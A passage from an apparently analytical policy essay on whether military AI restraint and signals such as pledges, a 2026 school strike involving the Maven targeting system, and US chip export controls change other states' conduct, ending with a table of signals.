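Later studies suggest that the effect has limits. *Adopting AI* (2023) found that average support for autonomous weapons rose only from 2.03 to 2.31 on its scale when the question described a situation as highly important to American national security. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China (*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*). Support varied with the risk that a weapon would hit the wrong target, but did not differ significantly between terrorist groups and aggressive states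 as the enemy. This doesn't contradict Horowitz, because an aggressive state might not have autonomous weapons.

Opposition to letting AI make the decision to kill has also persisted through several years of news about military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) compared support for six military uses of AI in nine countries, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

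All of this is evidence of what the public would accept, but it is weak evidence of what governments will decide. A rival's program may make it easier for an American or German minister to ask for money. The Russian army did not need public support to use the V2U, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on the officials who choose its weapons.

### Three cases of restraint

Restraint is more convincing when a government gives up something it wants. If it promises not to do something it never wanted to do, its rivals learn little about whether it would hold back when that was difficult. They would also give up no opportunity by joining the promise.

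#### Anti-satellite tests, 2022

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground or air. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test five months earlier. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968, which created more than 6,300 pieces of debris. According to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, over 2,500 pieces from China's 2007 test were still in orbit 18 years later.

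The United States gave up very little by pledging not to destroy satellites in weapons tests. It depends on satellites more than any other country, so it gains from cleaner orbits. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the United States had not said it intended to field a dedicated anti-satellite weapon since the Cold War, and that the pledge's wording would still allow it to develop one and test it without destroying a satellite. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) says the pledge confirmed what had been implicit US policy since 2008. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that such tests bring little advantage to anyone.

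Other states joined quickly. The Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022) reports that Canada joined in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October. All 27 members of the European Union had made the commitment by August 2023, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems* (2023). Counting Germany once, at least 33 states had then made the commitment, including the United States.

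But only four countries had ever destroyed a satellite this way: the United States, Russia (including the Soviet Union), China and India. Only the United States was among the 33. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the pledge in December 2022, by 155 votes to 9, China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. The pledge may have discouraged Japan or France from testing, although neither is known to have planned a test. A few years without a test by China, Russia or India would not prove much either, because the 16 tests came on average more than three years apart.

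If the United States broke the pledge, everyone would know, because a destroyed satellite leaves a cloud of debris that several countries can track. Any promise about human control of AI would lack this advantage.

#### Armed-drone exports, 2016

In October 2016 the United States and more than 40 other states issued a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones. They agreed that international law applies to these weapons and that exporters should consider a buyer's record of obeying it. They also stated that the declaration did not undermine any state's legitimate interest in making, selling or buying armed drones.

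The declaration mostly restated the United States' own 2015 export policy, and most of the other signatories had no armed drones to sell. China and Israel had armed drones to sell but did not sign. A follow-up effort to write detailed standards stalled. China kept selling armed drones and Turkey soon began selling them too, so if the declaration slowed their spread at all, the effect was too small to see in the counts of operators.

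#### Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024

In 2022 the United States adopted a policy of keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. That November, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep this control.

China changed its stated position about six months after Washington asked it to, which is more than the drone declaration achieved with any major exporter that hadn't joined it. But there is no public evidence that China had planned to let software launch nuclear weapons, and its statement included no way to check compliance. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the launch decision, since giving it to a machine would take away their greatest power. An officer with too few drone pilots, by contrast,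 has a reason to hand decisions to software.

None of the three cases shows a government giving up a weapon or a sale it badly wanted. President Richard Nixon gave up more in 1969, when he ended the American biological weapons program and ordered its stocks destroyed. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own program, which Russia admitted 20 years later. Most other states joined the treaty, and few are known to have broken it. But Nixon's advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones, so even this sacrifice was smaller than it looks.

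The costliest refusal in the AI dispute came from a company, Anthropic, which lost its Pentagon business over its two limits. The Pentagon found another supplier within hours, so foreign militaries saw no drop in American capability that they could match by limiting their own.

Chinese commercial hacking fell when US prosecutors charged Chinese officers, more than a year before Xi Jinping made any promise in the 2015 US–China cyber agreement. Penalties may therefore influence a rival more than a good example does, at least while the accused government has something to lose.

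### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a strike destroyed much of a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The dead children included boys, although early reports called it a girls' school. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died.

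By June the American government had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. AP (2026) reported in July that the government still had not directly accepted blame, more than four months after the attack. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so most of what is known about AI's role comes from unnamed sources.

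The accounts are fairly consistent. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst flagged that a building once listed as an Iranian naval facility had changed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, says the note went unseen because military computer systems did not share it. Reuters (2026) had reported in March that outdated targeting data might be to blame. According to a later Bloomberg investigation, summarized by EconoTimes, military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and the Maven Smart System recommended it for attack on the first day.

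Bloomberg's sources also said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people rather than AI. That is compatible with Bloomberg's account. People failed to correct the bad record, the software turned it into a recommendation, and people accepted the recommendation. Officers working without Maven might have made the same mistake using the same record, but they would have had more time to look at a recent satellite image.

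Some widely repeated claims go further than this evidence. Nobody has shown that Claude, as opposed to some other part of Maven, recommended the school. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the strike. In October, David Petraeus, a retired American general, gave his personal view that a person made the final decision. The strike is evidence about decision-support systems and how well people check them, not a known failure of an autonomous weapon.

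No military is publicly known to have paused or dropped AI targeting because of the strike. The Chinese military's newspaper praised the American campaign about two months after it, and Washington later expanded its own military AI programs. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, which relies on unnamed officials, reports that the Pentagon also went ahead with a plan to require Maven in every military branch by September.

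More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth asking how the military had used AI in Iran. The Senate committee's draft defense bill includes a database of failures that might help, but the bill is not yet law and covers much more than this case.

The strike may have changed so little partly because of what caused the error. An officer who wants to keep the software can say, with some truth, that the database needs fixing. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker who had no inside knowledge but thought the main problem was "how close the military object was to the school", not the AI.

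Militaries seem to respond more when a weapon disappoints its own users. Jordan, for example, put its Chinese drones up for sale because they performed badly. Even that kind of failure does not always deter buyers, since more countries bought the TB2 after Russia destroyed several of Ukraine's.

### Chips and data centers

The United States can also try to keep rivals from getting the hardware behind frontier models. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent remote access to such chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that licenses these exports.

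Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to ship advanced chips that it knows will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Linked data centers count as one. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted.

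A limit of 760 chips could hold back a company that wants to train a new frontier model, which takes many thousands, but it does much less to stop an army from running an existing one. China's DeepSeek R1, for example, can run on one or two servers with eight H100-class chips each. Small attack drones use a different kind of processor, which data centers don't use. So the limit could slow the next generation of Chinese analysis software while having almost no effect on future drones like the V2U.

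American policy has also both loosened and tightened within a year. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 31 that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licenses. These changes give Chinese companies good reason to look for Chinese chips, even when the current rule allows them to buy American ones.

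The history of drones suggests that such a control works only while there are few other sellers. The United States is in a stronger position with chips than it was with drones, because Nvidia designs most of the best chips and very few factories can make them. It is too early to see any effect from the November rule. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license.

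### Which signals come early enough

Sales are the earliest useful warning. Manufacturers advertise, governments announce contracts, and deliveries take months or years, so diplomats or rival suppliers have time to respond. A battlefield success is just as visible but leaves less time to respond. Morocco confirmed its order for TB2 drones only five months after the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh ended. Talk of an arms race is also easy to notice, but it starts long before countries act on it, and often they never do.

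Chip controls are public from the start, and within a year or so the gap between Chinese and American models should give some idea of whether they are working. Legal arguments and pledges are also public, but their effect on conduct can take a decade to appear. The lessons officers draw from a failure may never become public unless they appear in a budget or a training manual.

The confidence ratings below are judgments about whether each signal changes other states' conduct in the direction given.

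| Signal | Direction | Route | Best case | Contrary case | Confidence | Visible in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seller with few conditions | Speeds | Supply | Chinese and Turkish armed drones after 2011 | Italy flew unarmed American drones for 18 years | High | Yes, often years ahead |
| Publicized battlefield success | Speeds | Proof that it works | Azerbaijan's victory in 2020 | Almost no new operators for nine years after the first American drone strikes | Medium | Yes, by a few months |
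| Talk of a race | Speeds | Fear | The "missile gap" | Rivals' cyber units made no clear difference | Low to medium | Yes, with many false alarms |
| Open legal defense | Speeds | Permission | Allies' letters about Syria | China and Brazil rejected the argument | Low outside alliances | Partly |
| Cheap pledge | Slows | Permission | At least 33 states against destructive anti-satellite tests | No other state that had tested was among them | Low | The pledge is, its effect is not |
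| Penalties for a named practice | Slows | Expected cost | Chinese commercial hacking after 2014 | Russia's attack on Polish power plants | Medium if the target has much to lose | Yes, if someone counts violations |
| Failure that kills civilians | Slows | Blame | Congress's questions about Minab | Washington expanded military AI afterwards | Low | Rarely |
| Chip controls | Slows | Supply | Few armed drones while few states sold them | Open-weight models and small drone processors | Medium for new frontier models, low for autonomous weapons | Yes, within a year or so |
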